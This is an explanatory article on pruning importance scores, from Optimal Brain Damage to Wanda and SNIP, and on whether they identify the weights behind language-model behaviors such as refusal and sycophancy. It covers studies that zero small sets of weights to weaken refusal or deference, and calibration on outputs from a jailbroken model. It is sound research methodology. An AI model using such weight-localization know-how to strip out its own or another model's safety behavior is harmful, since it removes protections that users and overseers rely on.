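# Can pruning importance scores show which weights a behavior depends on?

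## Pruning scores and the claims now built on them

Pruning deletes weights from a neural network, usually to make the network smaller or faster. Engineers choose which weights to delete by giving each one an importance score, which estimates how much its removal would matter. Since 2024, AI safety researchers have also used these scores to look for the weights behind a particular behavior of a language model, such as refusing a harmful request, complying with one, or deferring to a user who is wrong.

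### Weights, loss and gradients

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by one or more tables of numbers (weight matrices), and passes on the result, usually after a simple nonlinear step. A weight is one number in such a matrix. Each row of the matrix produces one output number by multiplying each input by its weight in that row and adding the results. A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer, together with all the weights going into or out of it, so a single neuron in a large model has thousands of weights.

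Most language models today are transformers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Nearly all the weights are in the matrices of these two parts. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used in many of the experiments, has about eight billion weights.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response to a prompt is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of the response's tokens in turn, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that product. A response with probability one half has a loss of 0.69, and a response with probability one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9. The loss is always for a particular response, so on the same harmful prompt, a model has one loss for "I'm sorry, I can't help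 with that" and another for a list of instructions.

For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If the rate is 3, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network compute the whole gradient, even for billions of weights. Deleting each of those weights in turn and rerunning the model would take billions of runs, so people estimate the effect of a deletion instead.

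### What the scores were for

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla deleted weights to make networks perform better on new examples, need less training data and become faster. They defined a weight's "saliency" as the change in training error when the weight is set to zero, and estimated it from second derivatives. They then deleted the weights with the lowest saliency and retrained the rest. In a network that read handwritten zip code digits, they could delete some 1,500 of about 2,600 adjustable weights, or about 60%, and the error hardly changed after retraining. Random deletion raised the error so much that its curve did not fit on the same plot, so the ranking did contain real information. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), Hassibi and Stork kept the same aims but refined the estimate, because they found that pruning by the earlier scores often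 removed the wrong weights.

By 2015 the main reason for pruning was hardware limits. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, wanted large networks to run on phones. Fetching a number from off-chip memory took 640 picojoules, compared with 0.9 for adding two numbers, and a network with a billion connections running 20 times a second would use 12.8 watts on memory access alone. They used the simplest score, the magnitude of the weight, which can be computed without data. After several rounds of deleting small weights and retraining, the image classifier AlexNet went from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Retraining let them cut the network to about a tenth of its connections before accuracy fell, compared with about a third without retraining.

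Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) designed *SNIP* to avoid the cycle of training, pruning and retraining. They used the gradient on one small batch of examples to score the weights of an untrained network, then kept the highest-scoring weights and trained only those. A small digit classifier with 95% of its weights removed reached an error of 1.6%, compared with 1.7% for the full network.

Retraining a model with billions of weights takes a lot of compute, so the pruning method Wanda avoids it. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. Wanda's score combines the size of a weight with the size of its input, since a small weight on a very large input can matter more than a large weight on a tiny one. Sun and colleagues measured the inputs on 128 stretches of ordinary web text and deleted half the weights. LLaMA-7B's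 average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 60.0% to 54.2%, while deleting weights by magnitude lowered it to 46.9%. The 65-billion-weight model's average fell only from 67.0% to 66.7% with Wanda.

Some of these researchers also hoped to learn something about the network. A year before *Optimal Brain Damage*, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* proposed a relevance score for whole neurons and inputs, partly as a way to understand the network. One of their toy networks had four inputs but needed only one to get every answer right. Its connection strengths followed how well each input correlated with the answer, while the relevance score picked out the one input that sufficed. Hassibi and Stork mentioned that pruning could sometimes help extract rules. Lee and colleagues made a stronger claim. When they scored a network on images of a single digit, the surviving weights in the first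 layer traced the shape of that digit, which they took as clear evidence that the method keeps the right connections. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if black pixels are coded as zero, a weight attached to a pixel that stays black has a gradient of zero whatever the rest of the network does. A map of the surviving weights will therefore resemble the digit largely because the images do.

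### From the bottom of the ranking to the top

Compression deletes the lowest-scoring weights and is considered successful when the model changes little. The newer work looks at the highest-scoring weights and infers that a behavior depends on them. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) made this switch in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, the first prominent work to do so for the safety of language models. They reasoned that zeroing a weight with a small score has a negligible effect, so a behavior can be attributed to the weights with large scores. The clearest example of the reversal is *ConceptPrune* (2024), a method for image generators. Wanda zeroes a chosen share of the weights in each row of a matrix, starting from the lowest scores. *ConceptPrune* uses the same score but starts from the highest, so that the generator can no longer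 draw a particular concept.

More recent studies select very few weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights to make it comply less with harmful requests. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, deleted 1,000 weights, roughly one in ten million, to make a model defer less to users' false beliefs.

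Three decades of successful compression do not show that pruning scores identify the weights a behavior depends on. Suppose an engineer ranks a million weights by score and deletes the lower half. If the ranks within the upper half were shuffled at random, the engineer would still delete the same weights, get the same model and measure the same accuracy. No result at 50% deletion can therefore show whether the top thousand weights belong at the top. Deleting more weights leaves less of the ranking untested, but even a method that works at 99% deletion leaves the order within the last 1% untested, and the newer studies pick their weights from a much smaller fraction than that.

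Pruning to compress a model differs in other ways from zeroing weights to study a behavior. Han and colleagues retrained after deleting weights, and retraining can repair the damage from a badly chosen deletion. Someone studying a behavior does not retrain, because they want to measure the damage. Compression is also judged on broad averages such as test accuracy, so a model could stop refusing harmful requests and still keep its score on all seven tests that Sun and colleagues used.

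Compression results show that the top-ranked half of a model's weights, taken together, is enough for most of its ordinary performance. But this result concerns billions of weights and general ability, not a specific behavior. A high score can also mislead. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which deals with claims about how models explain their own answers, warns that a small set of components can score highly because they matter for fluent text in general. For example, a weight that helps produce any English sentence also helps produce a refusal, so it can score highly for refusal without being specific to it.

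The behavior may still depend on the high-scoring weights, but the score alone cannot show that it does, and the more careful users of these scores agree. Shapira and colleagues use their score only to select weights, and they measure every effect they report after setting those weights to zero.

### Weights that go by the name of neurons

The word "neuron" can mislead readers of these studies. Wei and colleagues use it for a single entry of a weight matrix, so when they put "safety-critical neurons" at about 3% of the model, they mean 3% of its weights. *ConceptPrune* also uses "weight neurons" for single entries. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, compare the units that different methods select: Wei and colleagues select single weights, a method called SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of a matrix, and a third group of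 researchers selects blocks of consecutive layers.

The 1,000 weights that Shapira and colleagues deleted would not fill one row of one of the model's matrices. They count as 1,000 neurons under Wei and colleagues' definition, but as less than one under the usual definition. Percentages of "neurons" from different studies can't be compared until it is clear what each group counted.

### What "depends on" can mean

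"Behavior B depends on weights S" can mean at least six different things. In the invented examples below, B is refusing harmful requests, the intact model refuses 98 of 100 such requests, and S is a set of 1,000 weights.

| Claim | Exact meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing S changes B | With S at zero, the measure of B moves up or down by more than it varies between repeated measurements | Refusals go from 98 to 91 |
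| S is necessary for B | With S at zero, B weakens; in the strict sense, B disappears | Refusals fall from 98 to 3 |
| S is sufficient for B | With S intact and every other weight at zero, B survives | A model stripped down to S still refuses 95 |
| S is specific to B | Removing S changes B and little else, on a stated list of other abilities | Refusals fall to 3, while arithmetic and coding scores stay within a point |
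| S is the only such set | No clearly different set of the same size passes the same test | No other 1,000 weights, near-copies of S aside, bring refusals down to 3 |
| S is the mechanism of B | A correct account exists of what S computes and how this produces B, and it predicts what happens when someone intervenes | S writes a "harmful" signal that later layers turn into an apology, and strengthening the signal makes the model refuse harmless requests |

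If S is necessary for B, removing S changes B. But a change in B doesn't show that S is necessary, since deleting S might make the model refuse more. Necessity also comes in degrees, which an average can hide. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats necessity as the claim that, without S, the output for a specific input would have been different. If removing S reduces refusals from 98 to 40, S was necessary for at least 58 of the original refusals and unnecessary for up to 40.

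Necessity and sufficiency are independent. If a model has two routes to a refusal and either is enough, each route is sufficient but neither is necessary. The model still refuses when one route is deleted, so an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the deleted route plays no part. If the model needs both routes at once, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

"Sufficient" also has a weaker sense in work on activations, the numbers that pass between layers while a model runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenter runs the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, inserts the activity of S from a run that had it, and looks for the behavior. The rest of the network runs as usual. Keeping S and zeroing everything else is a much stricter test, because S would then have to produce grammatical sentences too. Orgad and colleagues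 claim that their weights are necessary but explicitly do not claim that they are sufficient.

Evidence that weights are specific to one behavior is only as good as the set of other abilities tested. For example, refusing requires the matrix that turns a model's last layer into token probabilities, as does everything else the model writes. Testing arithmetic and coding would reveal this. But if the tests didn't include polite declining, they might not reveal that a set of weights matters both for refusing harmful requests and for politely declining harmless ones.

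The claim that S is the only such set has to be limited to sets of the same size, because adding weights to S will usually give a larger set whose removal also stops the behavior. Li and colleagues have a related requirement, that different collections of harmful prompts should lead to the same "safety region". But this tests the selection method, which could return the same thousand weights every time even if removing a different thousand would stop the behavior equally well.

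Calling S the mechanism is the strongest claim, because it requires an account of what the weights do as well as a list of which ones they are. One standard for such an account, causal abstraction, requires that changing a part of the description have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. In practice, people slide from the weaker claims to this one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes the typical case, in which an experiment shows that intervening on S changes B and the write-up then calls S the mechanism for B. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten hand-picked interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions that its causal claims required. The papers used several kinds of result, including the effects of deletions, as causal support without those assumptions. A second audit, in which two human coders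 reviewed 30 papers, found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

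## What each score computes

The ideal importance score for a weight w would be the change in loss from deleting only w, which is the loss with w at zero minus the loss with w at its trained value. The scores either estimate this change or replace it with a quantity that is easier to compute.

Most of them come from a Taylor expansion, which predicts the loss at a nearby point from its slope and curvature at the current point. Let g be the gradient of the loss for w, and let h be the second derivative, the rate at which g itself changes as w changes. Deleting w moves it by −w, so

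change in loss ≈ −w·g + ½·h·w²

The full expansion has further terms, which all the scores drop. If w = 0.2, g = −3 and h = 10, the slope term gives 0.6 and the curvature term 0.2. The predicted rise in loss is 0.8, which makes the response about 2.2 times less likely.

| Score | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The weight | The size of the weight |
| Optimal Brain Damage | The weight and its own second derivative | Predicted rise in loss when this weight alone goes to zero |
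| Optimal Brain Surgeon | The weight and the second derivatives for all pairs of weights | Predicted rise in loss after the other weights adjust to compensate |
| SNIP | The weight and its gradient on chosen responses | Predicted size of the change in loss, without its direction |
| Signed score | The weight and its gradient on chosen responses | Predicted change in loss, with its direction |
| Wanda | The weight and the inputs it receives on chosen text | Size of the change in the output of the weight's own layer |

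### Scores from curvature

In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun and colleagues kept only the curvature term, ½·h·w². They dropped the slope term because they scored the network after training had converged, when the loss is at a minimum and the slope is zero. At a minimum h is never negative, so by this estimate deleting a weight cannot lower the loss.

Second derivatives for pairs of weights describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on the other. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, had 6.5 million entries for a network of 2,600 weights. For a model with eight billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion. Le Cun and colleagues used only the diagonal of the table, where each weight is paired with itself, because computing it takes about as much work as computing the gradient. By dropping the other entries, they assumed that the effect of deleting one weight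 does not depend on which others are deleted.

The magnitude score follows from a cruder assumption, that h is the same for every weight. Ranking weights by ½·h·w² would then give the same order as ranking them by size. Hassibi and Stork pointed this out and found that the assumption failed on every problem they examined. Le Cun and colleagues found that deleting the smallest weights first raised the error much more than deleting those with the lowest ½·h·w², the score they had proposed.

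A more basic defect of magnitude for studying behaviors is that it uses no data. It ranks a model's weights the same way for refusing, arithmetic and writing French, so by itself it can't connect a weight to any of them. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If someone doubles a weight and halves the input that reaches it, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the weight's magnitude score doubles. Lee and colleagues similarly objected that different normalization layers (which rescale the numbers passing through a network) change the scale of the weights and therefore the score.

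Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian. It scores a weight w as w² divided by twice the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian. This is the predicted rise in error if w is set to zero and all the other weights are adjusted to compensate as well as possible. The method then makes those adjustments. Hassibi and Stork tested it on a nine-weight network trained on XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight to delete. Only the Optimal Brain Surgeon choice left a network that could solve the task. After either of the other deletions, retraining could not bring the error back to zero.

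Behavior studies measure the damage from zeroing weights while the rest of the model stays fixed, but Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates the damage that remains after the other weights adjust to compensate. Suppose an output adds the contributions of two weights, each equal to 1, that always receive the same input. Zeroing one weight and leaving the other unchanged halves the output, and Optimal Brain Damage gives the deleted weight a clearly positive score. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives it a score of about zero, because the other weight could rise to 2 and replace it.

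### SNIP keeps the slope

Lee and colleagues attached a switch to each weight, equal to 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is absent. They then computed how fast the loss changes as each switch starts to move down from 1. By the chain rule this rate is w·g, the slope term of the expansion apart from its sign. The SNIP score is its absolute value, |w·g|. (They also divided each score by the sum of all the scores, which does not affect the ranking.)

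Optimal Brain Damage drops the slope term and keeps the curvature term because it scores trained networks, which it assumes are at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. SNIP does the reverse because it scores networks before training, far from any minimum, where slopes are steep. A trained language model is closer to a minimum of its training loss, which is averaged over a huge amount of text. But researchers who study a behavior compute the loss on a few hundred chosen responses, and the slope of that loss is generally not zero. Orgad and colleagues, for instance, used harmful responses from a jailbroken version of the model, meaning one whose refusals they had bypassed.

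SNIP's score omits curvature. A weight of 1 with g = 0 and h = 10 gets a SNIP score of zero, although the expansion predicts that deleting it would raise the loss by 5.

A weight multiplies its input and adds the result to the output of its row, and everything later in the network depends on the weight only through that output. For a single token, the gradient is therefore the input times the rate at which the loss changes with the row's output. *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh, 2026) derives this for a network with one hidden layer. Up to a constant, SNIP for that token is the product of the sizes of the weight, the input and that rate of change, while magnitude uses only the size of the weight.

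Pham and colleagues also proved that in very wide, untrained networks, magnitude pruning keeps connections at a uniform rate throughout the layer, as random pruning does, while SNIP keeps more of them where the inputs are large and the later layers are sensitive.

### Wanda stops at the layer's output

Wanda has two of those three factors, the weight and the input. Its derivation needs no Taylor expansion. Deleting a weight removes one term, weight times input, from one output of the layer. If the weight is 0.5 and its input is 3 on one token and 4 on the next, the output changes by 1.5 and then by 2. Squaring these changes, adding them and taking the root gives 2.5, which is the weight's size times the norm of its inputs (the root of the sum of their squares, here 5). In general the score is

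|w| × norm of the inputs to w

Deleting a single weight changes the layer's output by exactly this amount. The amount is only approximate when several weights are deleted from the same row, because their effects can add up or cancel.

Sun and colleagues derived this formula from SparseGPT, an earlier pruning method that applies the logic of Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time, by ignoring the interactions between inputs. They described Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage that uses the layer's output in place of the network's loss. *Pruning at Initialization* (Bar and Giryes, 2023) derives the same product from a method for approximating matrix multiplication. In a linear model, keeping weights at random with probability proportional to this product gives the smallest expected error. *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* (2024) relates the formula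 to magnitude. If one multiplies each weight by the norm of its inputs and divides the inputs by the same number, ranking by magnitude gives Wanda's ranking, so Wanda corrects the scale problem on the input side.

The Wanda score does not measure how later layers use a row's output. A weight that strongly affects its row's output can score high even if the rest of the network barely uses that output. The formula does not include the loss, so the chosen response affects the score only through the layer's inputs while the model processes it. Wei and colleagues made the score slightly more specific to the response by counting inputs only at the response's tokens, not the prompt's. But a high Wanda score on refusals still means only that the weight has a large effect on its row's output while the model writes a refusal.

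Sun and colleagues designed Wanda around a known property of models above roughly six billion weights, in which a few input dimensions carry values about 100 times larger than the rest. A weight of 0.01 on one of these inputs scores as high as a weight of 1 on an ordinary one. These dimensions matter for predicting text in general, and zeroing them severely degrades the model, so compression should protect the weights attached to them. But they also make it harder to tell which weights a particular behavior depends on, because the same weights can rank high whether the calibration set contains refusals or recipes.

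Later work on compression uses gradients again. *Wanda++* (2025) cites evidence that first-order gradients still matter after accounting for inputs, and it adds to Wanda's score a gradient computed for one region of the network at a time.

### One example, three rankings

The table shows three weights, A, B and C, each from a different weight-matrix row, for a single token. The downstream effect is how much the log-probability of the chosen response rises when that matrix row's output rises by 1. The loss is the negative of that log-probability, so the signed score, w·g, is minus the product of the first three numbers in each table row.

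| Weight | Value | Input | Downstream effect | Magnitude | Wanda | SNIP | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1 | **2.0** | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | **2.0** | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **1.6** | +1.6 |

Each score ranks a different weight highest. Magnitude ranks A first because it is the largest weight. Wanda ranks B first because its large input makes up for its small value, although B's contribution has little effect on later layers. SNIP ranks C first, but by the first-order estimate, deleting C would make the response about five times more likely, while deleting A would cut the response's probability to about 37% of its original value.

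The example compares weights across rows because, on a single token, all the weights in a row have the same downstream effect, so Wanda and SNIP would rank them in the same order. The two scores can disagree within a row only because the downstream effect varies from token to token.

### Keeping or dropping the sign

SNIP drops the sign, so its score doesn't distinguish weights that support a response from weights that oppose it. Lee and colleagues did this deliberately. They were choosing connections for an untrained network, and they wanted to keep any connection with a strong effect in either direction because training could use it. They contrasted their score with Mozer and Smolensky's relevance score, which kept the sign to find the parts whose removal would do the least damage.

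A researcher who deletes weights from a finished model does not train it afterward. Suppose the researcher scores the three weights above with SNIP and deletes the top two, C and A. If the two effects add, the log-probability of the response rises by 0.6, so the response becomes about 1.8 times as likely, even though one of the deleted weights supports it.

Opposing components also exist in real models. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression*, studied mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. They removed experts one at a time and found that removing some of the 50 experts to which the router gave the most weight lowered the loss.

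Orgad and colleagues therefore kept the sign. They computed w·g on harmful responses, where a negative score means that deleting the weight would raise the loss and make the harmful response less likely. They ranked these supporting weights for deletion and excluded weights with positive scores, since those suppress harmful output. Shapira and colleagues also kept the sign when scoring weights for deference to users. Both groups dropped the sign on the preservation set, the ordinary tasks they wanted to protect. This is cautious because it also protects weights whose removal would, by the same estimate, improve performance on those tasks.

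Wei and colleagues used absolute values throughout, so their high-scoring weights on refusals can include both weights that support refusing and weights that push against it. Deleting both kinds together would have a smaller measured effect on refusals than deleting only the supporting weights. Magnitude and Wanda have no signed version that would distinguish the two kinds. Finding out whether a weight with a high Wanda score helps or hinders a response requires computing a gradient or deleting the weight and observing the effect.

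### Averaging before or after the absolute value

A weight may help on some calibration examples and hurt on others. If w·g is +0.1 on half the examples and −0.1 on the rest, averaging before taking the absolute value gives 0, while taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.1.

Both orders are called SNIP. Lee and colleagues averaged the loss over a batch of examples before taking the absolute value, so this weight would get 0. Wei and colleagues took the absolute value for each example and then averaged, so it would get 0.1. Orgad and colleagues averaged the signed scores, which again gives 0. Their order takes less compute and memory, because the average of the signed scores equals the score on the average loss. That requires only one gradient, rather than computing and storing one for each example.

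Whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second weight scores −0.04 on every example. Wei and colleagues take absolute values first, which gives the weight above a score of 0.1 and the second weight 0.04. Averaging first gives them 0 and 0.04, so the second, more consistent weight ranks higher.

The two orders suit different claims. Suppose the calibration set is half requests for malware and half requests for drug recipes, and the inconsistent weight supports refusals of the malware requests but opposes refusals of the others. This weight belongs on the list if the aim is to find out whether particular refusals needed it, but not if the claim is that deleting the selected weights reduces refusals overall, because deleting this one would barely change the average loss. The signed average is the better match for an overall claim, though it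 will miss weights that matter a great deal to one part of a mixed calibration set.

Some cancellation happens even when the absolute value comes first, because a response's loss, and so its gradient, is a sum over tokens. A weight that raises the probability of the first word of a refusal and lowers the probability of the third can end up with a score near zero on that example. Bar and Giryes worked out a case where cancellation is impossible, a linear model with absolute error as the loss and each input feature nonzero in only one example. SNIP's formula then reduces to the same product of weight and input size that Wanda uses.

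Wanda squares the inputs before adding them, so nothing cancels, but the score still depends on the choice of norm. Compare an input that is 100 on one token and 0 on 99 others with an input that is 10 on all 100 tokens. Both come to 100 under Wanda's norm. Adding up absolute values would give 100 and 1,000, and taking the largest value would give 100 and 10. Sun and colleagues tried all three and chose theirs because it tended to work better for compression. Their tests did not address how much a rare burst of activity should count when locating a behavior.

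### Which weights compete with each other

Which weights a score selects also depends on which weights are ranked against each other. Lee and colleagues ranked all the weights of a network in one list. Wanda ranks weights within each row and deletes the same share from every row. For language models, Sun and colleagues found this consistently better than ranking over a whole layer, even with plain magnitude as the score, but they saw no such advantage for image classifiers. *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* adjusts the remaining weights after pruning. It found ranking within rows slightly harmful in that setting, so it ranks over the whole layer.

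Wei and colleagues used the same row rule but selected the highest-scoring weights. Selecting the top 1% takes about 41 weights from each row of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, and the same share from every other matrix in every layer. It would do this even if all the weights that support refusals were in one layer of a 32-layer model. A chart of the selected weights by layer would look flat because of the selection rule alone, and a reader might mistake this for evidence that refusal is spread throughout the network.

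Wei and colleagues then removed from the selection any weight that also scores high on ordinary tasks, which can leave different numbers of weights in different rows. Every row started with the same quota, so a row has few weights left when many of its selected weights also scored high on ordinary tasks. The number left doesn't measure how much the refusal behavior depends on that row.

The row rule makes sense in compression, where it keeps any single output from losing most of its inputs, but there is no similar reason to expect each output to hold an equal share of a behavior. The rule also hides part of Wanda's main weakness, which is that its scores ignore how much a row's output matters later in the model. Multiplying all the weights in a row by ten multiplies their Wanda scores by ten but leaves their order within the row unchanged, so a row whose output matters little does not keep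 more of its weights because of the higher scores.

Ranking all the weights in one list can show that a behavior is concentrated in certain layers, but only if the scores are comparable across layers. SNIP scores are comparable in principle because each one estimates a change in the same loss. A Wanda score measures a change in the output of the weight's own layer, and layers work at different scales, so Wanda scores from different layers are not comparable. Ding and colleagues found that weights and activations in mixture-of-experts models grow with depth while gradients shrink, and that none of these trends matched the loss they measured when they removed parts of the layers. The highest Wanda scores in a single list could therefore come mostly from late layers only because the numbers there are larger.

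### How much the choice of score matters

Ding and colleagues also compared six scores by removing half the channels from the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a small mixture-of-experts model, varying only the score. A channel is one input dimension of an expert's weight matrix and all the weights attached to it, so for scores that involve weights, they combined the values along each channel. They then lightly fine-tuned the pruned model. The table gives the results on ARC-c (science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

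| Score for a channel | ARC-c | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 40.4 | 61.5 | 34.2 |
| Activation alone | 40.0 | 58.2 | 30.5 |
| Gradient alone | 39.0 | 51.7 | 26.8 |
| Activation times gradient | 38.7 | 46.3 | 26.2 |
| Weight times gradient (SNIP) | 39.2 | 41.5 | 24.4 |
| Weight times activation (Wanda) | 38.2 | 33.7 | 28.7 |
| Weight alone | 38.0 | 25.9 | 18.9 |

The gap between the best and worst of the six importance scores was only two points on the science questions (ARC-c), but 32 points on the mathematics problems. Testing on ARC-c alone would have made the six scores look nearly interchangeable.

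The scores also do not rank as their derivations would suggest, and adding a theoretically motivated factor to a score does not reliably improve it, at least for whole channels. SNIP, which includes a factor for downstream effects, beat Wanda on mathematics but lost to it on programming. Activation size, which leaves out both the weights and the loss, beat every other score on all three tests.

This experiment shows that scores with reasonable derivations can choose different parts of the same model, and that the resulting difference in performance can be large on one ability and very small on another. It does not show that activation size would be the best way to find the weights behind refusals, because it scored channels rather than single weights, kept the upper half of the ranking rather than deleting the very top, and fine-tuned the model before testing it.

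## Why a score for one weight can mislead about many

Each of these scores rates one weight with every other weight left in place, but researchers who study a behavior then delete hundreds or thousands of weights together. For example, Shapira and colleagues computed all their scores on the original model, set the chosen weights to zero in a single step, and never rescored the remaining weights. This shortcut causes no error if the weights act independently, but if they interact, the joint effect can be far larger or far smaller than expected from their individual scores.

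### The loss after removing a set

The Taylor expansion for one weight extends to a set of weights. Write g(w) and h(w,w) for the gradient and second derivative of weight w, and h(w,v) for the rate at which the gradient for w changes as another weight v changes. In an appendix, Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when every weight in the set goes to zero:

change in loss ≈ −Σ w·g(w) + ½ Σ w²·h(w,w) + Σ w·v·h(w,v)

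The first two sums run over the weights in the set, and the third runs over every pair of them. The first sum adds the single predictions, where −w·g is the signed score with its sign flipped, so that a positive number means a rise in loss. If all the other terms were zero, the n weights with the highest single predictions would also be the most damaging set of n weights. The second sum adds each weight's own curvature term. The third adds the interactions, which SNIP, the signed score and Optimal Brain Damage all leave out. Terms for triples and larger groups follow.

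Deleting 1,000 weights out of eight billion changes only a tiny fraction of the model, but it scales each of those weights down by 100%, so the slope may not be enough to predict the effect. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) studied the same product of weight and gradient. It proved that the product gives the effect of scaling weights up or down by a small percentage, with an error that grows as the square of the percentage.

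The number of interactions also grows much faster than the number of weights. A set of 1,000 weights has 1,000 scores but 499,500 pairs. If the average interaction were only 1/500 the size of the average score, and all the interactions pushed the same way, their total would be about as large as the total of the scores. Interactions in mixed directions would mostly cancel, but we can't tell from the individual scores which case applies.

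Selecting the highest-scoring weights can make this worse. When two weights feed the same output, they interact in proportion to the product of their contributions, where each contribution is the weight times its input. A score that favors large contributions therefore also favors large interactions.

Shapira and colleagues add that the size of the omitted terms depends on where the loss curves sharply. If it does so in only a few directions, and each direction combines very many weights, deleting a few weights hardly moves the model along any of them, so the omitted terms stay small. But if the sharp curvature belongs to one or two individual weights and the selection includes them, the omitted terms can be large even if few weights are deleted. If the loss curves equally in all directions, deleting a few weights involves as much curvature as any other change of the same size.

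### Saturation and redundancy

Suppose a model gives a response with probability 1/(1+e^(−z)), so the loss is ln(1+e^(−z)). Two weights each contribute 5 to z. With both in place, z is 10 and the response has a probability of 99.995%.

| Weights removed | Probability left | Rise predicted by the scores | Rise predicted with second-order terms | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.3% | 0.00023 | 0.00079 | 0.0067 |
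| Both | 50% | 0.00045 | 0.0027 | 0.69 |

The scores are about 30 times too low for one weight and about 1,500 times too low for both together. The second-order terms, including the interaction between the two weights, barely help, because the curvature is also close to zero at z = 10. The loss is flat near the starting point and only becomes steep further down, so nothing measured there reveals the drop.

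The example contains two separate errors. One comes from saturation. The slope of this loss is the probability the model gives to everything other than the response, here 0.005%, so every score shrinks as the model becomes more certain. The other comes from redundancy, and measuring each deletion exactly would not remove it. The true effects of deleting each weight alone add up to 0.013, about a fiftieth of the effect of deleting both, because either weight is nearly enough without the other.

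Saturation distorts the ranking of weights when a calibration set mixes tokens the model is sure of with tokens it is not, because it shrinks some scores much more than others. A weight that contributes only 0.1 to a token the model is undecided about, with z at 0, gets a score of 0.05. That is 220 times the score of a weight that contributes 5 to the near-certain token. For example, a well-trained chat model may be almost certain to open its reply to a bomb-making request with an apology, but undecided about whether to continue with "help" or "assist". Scores computed on the whole reply would then rank weights that affect the choice of words above weights that affect whether the model refuses.

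Redundancy can also give a useful weight a score of zero. Suppose an output equals the larger of two weights, 5 and 4. The smaller weight has a gradient of zero, and deleting it changes nothing, so it scores the same as a weight the network never uses. But if the larger weight is deleted, the smaller one supplies the whole output. Deleting the larger weight alone lowers the output by 1, and deleting both lowers it by 5.

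Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone, so no score computed from those quantities can tell them apart.

They also measured a real case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Three attention heads (parallel units within the attention part of a layer) help produce that name. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to about 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

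Gong and colleagues found the backups by removing the three main heads and then checking which other heads had become more important. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model and 50% for guessing. Behavior studies score weights once and delete them together, so they don't check which remaining weights have become more important. If some of the behavior survives the deletion, weights that scored near zero may be sustaining it.

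### Counting one effect several times

The opposite error occurs when weights work in sequence. Suppose an output is a·b, with a = b = 1. Deleting a lowers the output by 1, and the score for a predicts this exactly. The same holds for b. The two scores sum to 2, but deleting both weights lowers the output by only 1.

In this case the interaction term corrects the sum by adding back 1. With three weights in sequence, a·b·c, the single scores sum to 3 and the pairwise terms add back 3, so the second-order prediction is that deleting all three does nothing. Getting the correct answer of 1 requires a term for all three weights together. A path through a 32-layer network can pass through dozens of weights in sequence, and there is no particular reason to expect an expansion that stops at pairs to be accurate there.

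Overcounting is a bigger problem for interpreting the ranking than for choosing which weights to delete. If a behavior depended entirely on one path of 30 weights, deleting any one of them would stop it, and all 30 could score equally high. A reader might conclude that the 30 weights contribute to the behavior separately. If only a fixed number of weights can be deleted, most of them could also lie on the same path while a second path stays intact. For the same reason, the sum of a set's scores does not measure what share of the behavior the set is responsible for.

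*Accordion* (2026) studies a language model of the same name that can run some of its layers a second time. It reports how much the loss rose when the second-pass contributions of three layers were removed, separately and then together. For layers 7 to 9, the separate removals raised the loss by a total of 0.0247 per token, while the joint removal raised it by 0.0081. In four sets of adjacent layers, the joint effect was 15% to 33% of the sum of the separate effects, compared with 96% to 103% in four sets of layers spaced apart. Whether separate effects add up may therefore depend on where in the network the components sit.

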